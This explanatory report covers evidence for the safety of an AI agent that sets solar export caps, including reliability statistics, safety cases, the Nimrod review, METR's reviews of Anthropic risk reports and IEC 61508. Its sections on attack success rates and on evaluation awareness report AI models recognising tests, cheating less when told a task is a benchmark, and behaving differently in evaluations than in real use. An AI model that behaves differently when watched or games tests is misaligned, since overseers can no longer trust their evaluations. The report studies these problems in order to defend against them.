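| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 149 | 8.7% | 5.2–14.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 of 149 | 12.1% | 7.8–18.3% |

These intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when failures are few. They overlap heavily, but there could still be a real difference between the models. Because both models faced the same sessions, a more sensitive test can compare them by counting only the sessions that one model passed and the other failed.

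Claude shared six of its 13 failures with at least one other model, so it shared at most six with Gemma. If it shared all six, Claude failed seven sessions that Gemma passed, and Gemma failed 12 that Claude passed. Two equally robust models would differ by at least that much about 36 per cent of the time. If they shared fewer failures, the evidence for a difference is weaker. If the true failure rates were 8.7 and 12.1 per cent, a test with separate sessions for each model would need about 1,300 sessions per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

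Larger samples reduce only the error due to chance. An interval around a replay score accounts for chance variation within that set of attacks, but not for how the score might change with a different set. For the fresh attacks, Lee and colleagues give Claude an interval of 33.7 to 41.4 per cent, far above the interval for its replay score.

### The case against testing alone

Rare failures were already hard to measure in tests of aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

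Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed bugs and extrapolated from the improvement. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They calculated that, if this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running.

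Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but testing may not be able to show by how much. Suppose a system uses the majority vote of three separately written programs, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But someone has to show that the failures are independent. Joint failures could be thousands of times more common than independence predicts and still never appear in a feasible test, so the tester again has to rule out failures too rare to observe.

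Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to believe. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t clean hours will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After a year of testing without a failure, the chance of another year without one is only 50 per cent. An assessor who then believes that the system fails once per billion hours must have had very strong reasons to believe it beforehand. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advised giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

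#### The exception for slow systems

None of this rules out measuring more modest rates. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that engineers who only follow a standard that has no numerical requirements may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

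Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions slowly in service but that testers can run quickly. An aircraft's controls may process ten inputs a second, and a test cannot run much faster than that. The solar agent sets only two caps an hour on each street. If each simulated decision takes ten seconds, the digital twin can simulate an hour on that street in 20 seconds.

Bounding the failure rate on one street at 10⁻⁵ per hour requires 300,000 simulated hours without a failure, or 600,000 half-hour episodes. One copy of the agent could run them in 69 days. Xia's 1,500 episodes cost $61, or about four cents each, so at that price the test would cost about $24,000. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require six billion episodes and cost about $240 million.

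So the utility would lack the money and time to test against the strictest targets, but not the lower ones. The twin's limits are a more serious obstacle. Suppose the real street enters a state the twin cannot represent once in 10,000 half-hours, such as a neighbour's faulty battery charger pulling down the voltage on one phase. If the agent always fails in that state, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, and six billion clean runs in the twin would not reveal it.

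### What can make up for the missing tests

#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, because they have read its code or proved parts of it correct. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with test results. It normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, which a group around Littlewood and Strigini helped develop, the assessor makes only one or two limited statements and then assumes the worst prior consistent with them.

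Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less strict target p. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n clean trials, the probability that the system meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For example, the utility wants to show that its gate fails at most once in 1,000 demands. After reviewing the code, the assessor is 90 per cent sure that it fails at most once in 10,000. About 830 trials without a failure then raise the probability that the gate meets the target to 95 per cent, whereas the rule of three requires 3,000 trials. The two figures of 95 per cent differ slightly in meaning, because the rule of three gives a confidence level and not a probability. If the assessor had been only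 50 per cent sure, the utility would have needed about 3,270 trials, so prior evidence this weak saves no testing.

For extreme reliability targets, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, as Littlewood and Strigini argued. If the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, 10,000 hours without a failure can multiply the odds that the system meets it by at most 1.00001.

The method suits the gate because a gate can be a short program that a person can read. No one can inspect a large language model and say with 90 per cent confidence that it will set an unsafe cap at most once in 10,000 requests. An assessor could cite the record of an earlier model, but would first have to explain why the new one should behave the same way.

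#### Simple, independent protection

The utility can also accept a higher rate of unsafe caps from the agent if the local controller corrects most of them. If tests support a rate of at most one unsafe cap in 100, and separate tests show that the controller fails to correct at most one unsafe cap in 1,000, then at most one cap in 100,000 leads to harm. Showing this directly would take 300,000 trials without a failure, while testing the two parts separately takes 300 and 3,000. Since each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the utility can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold.

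As with the agent and the gate, a shared cause of failure weakens this result. If one in 100 of the agent's failures has a cause that also disables the controller, the rate at which both fail rises to about 1 in 9,000.

Testers can look for shared causes of failure without waiting for the agent to fail. They feed in false readings or wrong records, or cut a connection, then force an unsafe cap and see whether the controller still lowers it. These tests cover only the shared causes the testers thought of, which is a good reason to keep the last protection very simple. For example, an inverter that measures the voltage at its own terminals and disconnects above a fixed limit has few causes of failure in common with a language model.

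#### Gradual exposure

A limited trial also produces evidence, and the rule of three shows how fast to expand it. A trial on five streets with 20 sunny half-hours a day produces 9,000 caps in 90 days. If none of them is unsafe, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe caps is 1 in 3,000.

On 500 streets, the agent would set 10,000 such caps a day. The trial results are still compatible with an unsafe cap rate of 1 in 3,000, which would mean more than three unsafe caps on the first day. Expanding to ten streets, then 20, then 40 keeps the number of failures consistent with the evidence small at each stage. This limits how many homes a wrong estimate can affect, although the utility doesn't learn more from each cap.

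### Where agents break the assumptions

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the same conditions as real use, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption is hard to meet when testing agents, and attackers add another difficulty.

The 9,000 caps from the trial are a good example of correlated trials. All five streets lie under the same clouds, and the agent may make the same mistake on each of them. Survey statisticians correct for this with

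effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. The trial has 100 caps a day. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 9,000 caps are worth about 830 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 275. Running one simulated afternoon 1,000 times has the same weakness. It measures very precisely how the agent handles that afternoon.

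Test conditions also differ from real use. The agent that failed 2 per cent of its ordinary simulated cases and half of those with faulty sensors would fail about 2 per cent of the time if sensors were faulty in one case in 1,000. If a bad software update disrupted a fifth of the sensors, it would fail nearly 12 per cent of the time. With separate results for each group, the utility can recalculate the rate for any mix of conditions, but somebody still has to estimate the mix.

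Suppose the vendor replaces the model every six months. In that time the agent accumulates about 2.2 million hours across 500 streets. Even with no failures and every hour counted as independent, this gives an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per street per hour, which is in the SIL 1 range. The utility can't improve on that bound by running the agent for longer, because the old record does not carry over to the new model without evidence that the two behave alike.

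Sensors fail regardless of how the agent will respond, but an attacker will choose inputs that work. Claude's 8.7 per cent attack success rate applies to the mix of sessions the researchers replayed. If nobody attacks the plant, attacks cause no failures. If an attacker finds one of the 13 successful sessions and it works reliably, the other 136 are irrelevant and the success rate approaches 100 per cent. An attack success rate is therefore not a failure probability, and no safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to it.

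The same gate can have different failure rates under different attacks. Xia's repaired gate approved 11 per cent of unsafe requests under attacks chosen to defeat the ordinary gate, and 20 per cent under attacks chosen to defeat the repaired one. Nobody can convert either figure into failures per year without predicting future attacks, which are likely to become more frequent once people learn that one works.

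Attack results are still useful for comparing two versions of an agent under the same attacker and budget. A single successful attack proves that a route to harm exists. A run of failed attacks proves much less, and the rule of three applies to it only if future attackers resemble the red team.

### When the model recognises a test

A test may also mislead because the model has noticed that it is being tested. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its testing of models before release. In 96 per cent of cases in one of those tests, an alignment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

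A model may consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and neither necessarily changes what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction and argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much such awareness alters Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic does report that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, a judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. This does not show whether the awareness made those choices safer or more dangerous.

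Experiments on the effect have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment in one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

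*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. Test results may therefore depend more on what a model thinks the tester wants than on whether it suspects a test.

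The 96 per cent figure means that the utility can't assume the solar agent takes its tests for real service. The same rate may not apply to tests on a digital twin, because an alignment evaluation typically puts the model in a contrived situation to see whether it misbehaves, while most twin tests are dull sequences of voltages and caps. The figure also doesn't show that the agent would hide dangerous behaviour from the utility. More trials do not help, because if the agent treats the twin as an exercise, it may do so in all 30,000 runs, and the rule of three would then bound its failure rate only in exercises.

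The utility can measure part of the effect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both how models behave and how well they can tell evaluation from deployment. Engineers can run a similar check by repeating the same afternoons with and without a line stating that the street is simulated, and with different stated purposes. If the rate of unsafe caps changes, the test results depend on what the agent believes.

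Testers can also remove clues that the agent is being tested, such as round-number demand or a device named "test", and use recorded telemetry with its gaps and noise. Routinely comparing the replica with the live agent would expose a difference on ordinary days, but not in rare, dangerous cases, because the utility has no live decisions to compare for those.

Tests of the gate do not have this problem, because a program that recalculates the voltage and compares it with 440 does the same thing whether the houses are real or simulated.

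## What counts as adequate assurance evidence?

Testing alone cannot show that the solar agent fails rarely enough, so the utility also needs design reviews, hazard analysis and operating records, along with a safety case that explains why all this evidence together is enough. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Their use has since spread to car manufacturing, healthcare and high-rise building safety. Engineers are supposed to start the safety case when development starts, so that it can still change the design, and maintain it until the system is retired.

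### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the gate rejects every cap that would put a house above 440 volts". Evidence is a record that somebody can examine, such as a test log or cable survey. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The context specifies what the claim covers, including the streets, season and software versions. Assumptions are statements the case relies on without proof, for example that nobody has tampered with the smart meters.

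It is easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Suppose the utility supports its claim about the gate with a log of 10,000 correct refusals. The log shows only that the gate worked in those cases. The utility also needs to argue that the tests included the kinds of false readings and wrong records the gate will receive, and that the live gate has the same settings as the tested one. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published safety case for an AI system, which presents evidence for a claim of no risk of novel cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two.

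Many engineers draw the case in goal structuring notation (GSN), which gives each part its own shape. Claims, called goals, are rectangles, and arrows lead down from the top goal to smaller ones. A parallelogram holds the strategy, which is the reason for dividing a goal as it is, such as "argue over each cause of overvoltage in the hazard analysis". A finished branch ends in a circle that names an item of evidence, and a small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. Context goes at the side in rounded boxes, and assumptions go there in ovals. If a cable survey turns out to be wrong, an engineer can find its circle and follow the arrows back up to see which claims are now in doubt.

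### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York has published two methods that specify what evidence engineers should collect, which GSN does not. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced AMLAS, which applies to a single machine-learning component. Its six stages cover, in order, the component's role in system safety, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers use the evidence they gather to fill in ready-made fragments of argument, called patterns.

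AMLAS would suit a small model that forecasts demand on each street. The utility could require that forecasts never exceed actual demand by more than a set amount, ensure that the training data include public holidays, and test the model on days outside the training data. AMLAS suits the agent's language model less well because the utility rents it and probably cannot examine the training data or the training process. The utility would therefore have almost no evidence for two of the six stages.

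SACE covers the whole system in its surroundings and, as Lloyd's Register Foundation explains, sits above AMLAS. Its eight stages start with the operating context and the hazardous scenarios. Engineers then define a safe way of operating, derive requirements, check the design, manage hazardous failures, plan for operation outside the intended context, and verify the result. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an iterative method for domains that are complex but known. The stage on operation outside the intended context is especially useful here because the solar grid is reasonably well known, but the notes and messages the agent might read are not. This stage would require the utility to state what happens when the substation is already at 442 volts or all the readings stop, and to show that something other than the agent will detect the problem.

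### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 tries to counter this by requiring a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The finished case records each defeater and the response to it.

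*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in that case is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, but there is a defeater (a reason for doubt) against the evidence for it. The developer can show that the defeater is wrong or change the system to mitigate it. Otherwise it becomes a residual doubt, which somebody must accept before the system enters service. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case has failed.

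*Assurance 2.0* (2020) also sets a stricter standard of logic than most safety cases meet. It limits arguments to five kinds of building block and calls for deductive reasoning wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the main claim must be true as well. This often requires a side claim that justifies the step from the sub-claims to the main claim. For example, "every cause of overvoltage is under control" follows from sub-claims about four causes only with the side claim that there is no fifth. An engineer who has to defend that side claim has a good reason to ask the field crews what else changes the voltage, and might learn about the tap changer.

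*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a way to score the list of defeaters, called Baconian probability. Engineers who have resolved nine of ten defeaters write the score as 9|10. The score counts the defeaters that remain but does not measure how dangerous they are. The tenth could be a typing error in a manual or a fault that disables every safeguard. Under Assurance 2.0, practitioners decide how much confidence is enough for a particular system.

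### Safety cases for frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have been interested in safety cases since about 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates. They object mainly that this work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release and bases its safety case on that result. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the bird-strike test is only one part of its safety case.

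The solar utility cannot change how its vendor trained the model, but it can design the gate, the permissions and the fallback around a model it does not fully trust. It can therefore answer much of the objection through the design of the whole system.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) starts from the problem that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which agents lack. It offers reusable templates and sorts arguments into types, including comparative ones. In a comparative argument, the solar utility could argue that the agent causes no more overvoltages than the fixed program it replaces. Engineers can run both on the same simulated days, which makes this claim much easier to support than an absolute failure rate. But the comparison is of little use if the fixed program was not safe enough.

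### A compact case for the solar agent

The top claim for the solar agent might read: "With agent version 7, gate version 3 and the current local controllers, the risk that an export cap leaves any house on the listed streets above 440 volts for more than 60 seconds is as low as reasonably practicable." The context limits the claim to 500 listed streets and one summer. The main assumption is that no attacker controls both the house meters and the inverters.

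| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know how a cap can cause an overvoltage | Hazard analysis, near misses from the trial | Operators and field crews looked for missing causes |
| The gate refuses unsafe caps | Code review, tests with false readings and wrong records, attacks adapted to the gate | The program is short enough to read, and testers scored it by the true voltage |
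| Local equipment corrects any unsafe cap that gets through | Bench tests of every model of controller and inverter on the streets | The tests worked with the agent and gate switched off |
| The utility will notice if any of this stops being true | Change records, control charts, fallback drills | Staff have practised the response and timed it |

No sub-claim states that the agent chooses safe caps. Its test results still matter, because an agent that proposes fewer unsafe caps gives the gate fewer chances to miss one. But if the top claim depended on the agent's judgement, the utility would have to show that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, which nobody can yet do convincingly.

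#### Two defeaters

The first defeater is that a false voltage reading could mislead both the agent and the gate. The utility responds with a gate like Xia's, which uses readings from independent meters at the houses. Attackers who adapt can still get some unsafe caps past such a gate, so the utility also relies on the inverters' own overvoltage cut-off. The case still records a residual doubt, because an attacker who could also change the inverters' settings might succeed.

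The other defeater is that the recorded cable resistance may be wrong. Suppose crews have measured it on 460 streets and the utility has only old records for the remaining 40. More simulation would not show whether those records are right, because the simulator uses them too. So the utility removes the 40 streets from the top claim and leaves them on the 20-kilowatt fallback until a crew can measure them. The case now covers fewer streets, but the defeater no longer applies to any of them.

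### From recommending to acting

If the agent only recommends caps, the operator becomes one of the safeguards, and the case needs a sub-claim that operators reject unsafe proposals. Suppose each street produces one proposal every sunny half-hour. An operator who spends two minutes on each proposal can cover 15 streets, which produce 300 proposals on a day with 20 sunny half-hours. If one proposal in 100 is unsafe and the operator misses 40 per cent of the three unsafe ones, about one unsafe cap a day takes effect.

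An agent that acts could cover all 460 streets and set 9,200 caps in the same period, of which 92 would be unsafe. A gate that misses 3 per cent of the unsafe caps would let about three through. The chance that a cap that takes effect is unsafe would fall from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 3,300, but the number of unsafe caps per day would more than double because the agent sets so many more. If the local controllers fail to correct one unsafe cap in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated to the gate's, one would go uncorrected about every 360 sunny days, or perhaps about every two years.

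| | The agent recommends | The agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard before a cap takes effect | The operator, perhaps with a gate | The gate |
| Most important evidence | Planted-error tests at normal workload | Tests of the gate with false data and adaptive attacks |
| Likely defeater | Operators approve without reading | The gate shares the agent's data |
| Extra security evidence | Tests of what the operator's screen shows | Tests of the agent's path to the controllers |
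| If the agent stops | Operators continue by hand | The fallback takes over 460 streets |

Thapa and colleagues recommend that, for high-risk or irreversible actions, an AI system's authority be limited, observable and reversible by default, with a human fallback. The utility can reverse an export cap within a minute, so the solar agent fits that default better than an agent that doses chlorine.

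### Seven tests of the evidence

Suppose the vendor reports to the utility that the agent passed 99.2 per cent of 10,000 test cases. Before adding that figure to the safety case, the utility can ask seven questions about it.

| Test | What the utility asks | How the vendor's report might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Did the tests use our version, tools and streets? | The vendor tested an older model on a generic grid |
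| Coverage | Did they include every unsafe action in our hazard analysis? | The tap changer never moved |
| Independence | Could the agent and the test be wrong for the same reason? | The correct answers came from the same cable records |
| Adaptive attack | Did the attackers know the defences and adjust to them? | Testers replayed last year's attacks |
| Traceability | Can an engineer get from the claim to the raw logs? | The vendor supplied only totals |
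| Currency | What has changed since, and when does the result expire? | The vendor has updated the model |
| Residual risk | Who accepted what remains, and could they have refused? | "The project team" approved it |

A strong result on one test does not make up for failing another. Of the seven tests, traceability takes the least effort to check. An assessor picks a few claims at random and asks an engineer who did not write the assurance case to find the logs that support them.

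The last test concerns the decision to accept the residual risk on this evidence. Whoever makes it should have the authority and budget to keep the agent out of service, and should sign a specific statement, such as "I accept that about one unsafe cap every two years may go uncorrected on these streets, until 30 September". Someone who has to sign that statement is more likely to ask how the two-year figure was estimated, although the signature itself does not make the houses safer.

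### As low as reasonably practicable

The top claim uses a phrase from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is not reasonably practicable if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Whoever creates the risk must prove that disproportion. ALARP is therefore stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, which rejects a precaution if it costs even slightly more than it saves. In practice, risks above an upper limit are also unacceptable, however expensive they would be to reduce.

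Suppose each uncorrected unsafe cap causes £20,000 of harm, including an allowance for possible injuries. At one every two years, the expected harm is £10,000 a year. A second set of independent meters would cost £15,000 a year and prevent nine in ten of these incidents, saving £9,000 a year. The cost is about 1.7 times the saving, which is hardly a gross disproportion, so the utility should probably install the meters. Replacing every cable might cost £2 million a year, at least 200 times what it could save, and ALARP would not require that. There is no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but the worse the possible harm, the higher the ratio must be before the utility can reject a measure.

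The incident rate is the weak point in this calculation. If unsafe caps go uncorrected ten times as often as the utility thinks, the meters would save £90,000 a year and easily pay for themselves. The tests cannot rule that out, which is another reason to install the meters.

The amount of evidence should also depend on the consequences of failure. For an agent that drafts outage summaries, a short case and regular spot checks may be enough, provided somebody reads the source documents before acting on a summary. The solar agent needs the case described above. For the chlorine agent, the utility should want a physical limit on the dosing pump, an outside assessor, and evidence that the limit holds even if every computer on the site produces wrong outputs.

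### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases can also make people less careful. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated how the case had missed the danger.

The judge listed the failings of the Nimrod safety case again in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He said the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft played no part, and few of them knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40 per cent of the risks were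 still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. A Baconian score of 6|10 would have been accurate but would not have shown which risk mattered.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Review's explanation that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This confirmation bias reduced the analysis to paperwork. An operator of the solar agent could make the same assumption after two summers without an incident.

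The Nimrod case was not an isolated lapse. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms from researchers and practitioners, including that guidance on how to build a good argument is weak and that assurance cases express uncertainty poorly. For frontier AI, Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of making such cases.

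Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly. The Review found that a competent case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It recommended short cases that the operators help to write, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors to manage risks rather than assume safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They agree with Greenblatt about the danger of paperwork, but reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

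There is little direct evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents. The Nimrod is a single aircraft, studied because it crashed, and studies of practitioners record what engineers think of the method. Assurance 2.0 gives reviewers a reason to look for doubts, but they may still list only the ones they can answer. A utility could test its reviewers much as it tests its operators, by planting ten flaws in a copy of the safety case, such as a missing hazard or a test log from the wrong version, and counting how many they find. If they find four, the real case probably contains flaws they missed too.

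### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best recent example of an outsider checking an argument of this kind involves the *Risk Report* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published in August. One part of the report covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That part is structured much like a safety case, with eight main claims and a list of limitations.

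The third claim is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". It rests on four sub-claims, none of which is stated as strongly. For example, experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", and experiments with deliberately adversarial training make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken more than one of the sub-claims.

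METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

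In a safety case, this amounts to accepting the top claim while rejecting much of its support, and the remaining support may not last. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion has to be reconsidered with every more capable model. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would miss this. The solar utility would have the same problem if its case assumed that the agent was too limited to find a way around the gate.

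METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but found several supporting claims weak. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

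### Who should assess the case?

A utility's own engineers know the local area and can read every log, but they work for managers who may already have promised the board that the agent will be deployed. The vendor knows the model best and hears about failures at other utilities, but it wants to keep the contract. An outside assessor has less at stake in the result but usually knows less about the system, and often depends on the organisation under assessment for access and payment.

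The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, alongside the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team. None of the three had the daily experience of the people who maintained the aircraft. A solar utility's field crews have similar first-hand knowledge of its cables.

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much an assessor's terms can vary, even between the same two organisations.

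| Assessment | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus 10 working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it, and METR signed off the final version |
| Misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| AI research, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

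METR (2026) was not paid for the September assessment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still depended on the company for information. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October, under which six METR staff would have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team and the company would have no veto over their published risk analysis.

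Greater access did not make the evidence easier for outsiders to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it found most useful. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. METR could disclose that it had made redactions and describe them in general terms, so readers at least know what they have to take on trust. A utility also has good reasons to keep its network maps secret. It could give its regulator the full assurance case and publish a shorter version that lists what was left out.

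Internal and outside reviews can also complement each other. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with one review by an internal team and another by METR. The August 2026 report adds a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. An AI reviewer may spot contradictions in 186 pages faster than a person, but a model reviewing a case about models like itself could share the faults the case is supposed to rule out. For the same reason, the solar agent should not assess its own safety case.

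The utility should write the solar agent's assurance case with help from operators and field crews. The vendor supplies evidence about the model. An outside assessor tries to refute the argument and reruns a sample of the tests from the raw logs. The contract should guarantee the assessor access to those logs and the same fee whatever the verdict. It should also let the assessor send a dissenting opinion directly to the person who accepts the risk.

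Earlier drafts of a review also matter as evidence. When Anthropic planned changes to an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. If the solar utility's assessor objects to the gate tests and later withdraws the objection, the person who signs for the risk should be able to see whether the utility improved the gate or only changed its description of it.

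## Which technical standards apply?

An assessor who objects to the solar agent's gate tests needs more than personal judgement to support the objection, and can cite technical standards. Most of the relevant standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often work together. A full standard usually sets requirements, and a technical specification (TS) can set them for subjects that experts are still working out. A technical report (TR) only gives information, so nobody can be certified against it. No single document covers the whole solar agent, so the utility has to identify which ones apply to each part.

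### IEC 61508 and safety functions

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 analyse the hazards, decide how much each safety function, such as the gate, must reduce the risk, and assign that function a safety integrity level (SIL). Higher SILs have stricter rules for design, testing and review. For each level, the standard's tables rate individual techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

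IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new part on software, covers a specification of safety requirements, a validation plan, module and integration tests, verification, and procedures for later changes. Developers also write a safety manual that justifies their claims about the software. IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies.

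The standard suits the gate well because "Refuse any cap that would put the calculated voltage above 440 volts" is an exact requirement, and the program is short enough to check against it. The agent must choose a good cap from whatever forecasts, notes and messages arrive, and nobody can write a complete specification for that.

#### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, argue that the current edition, from 2010, practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, citing table entries that list AI as not recommended at SIL 2 or above. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a narrower reading, in which the 2010 edition treats AI as a way to correct faults and to reconfigure a control system after a fault occurs. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the entry is neutral at SIL 1,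 and elsewhere the edition describes AI as a very efficient aid to forecasting faults and planning maintenance.

The narrow reading is probably right, since an agent that sets export caps is not correcting faults in a controller, but the choice of reading makes little practical difference. The rest of the standard requires predictable software that engineers can specify in advance, understand and verify, and a language model would fail those requirements even if IEC deleted the entry about AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) concludes that looking up safety measures by SIL hardly works for machine learning. It proposes that engineers choose measures for each system and use an assurance case to argue that those measures are sufficient.

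#### The third edition

A replacement for the 2010 edition is almost ready. The final vote on its main parts closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC had not published them by early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* predicts publication in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

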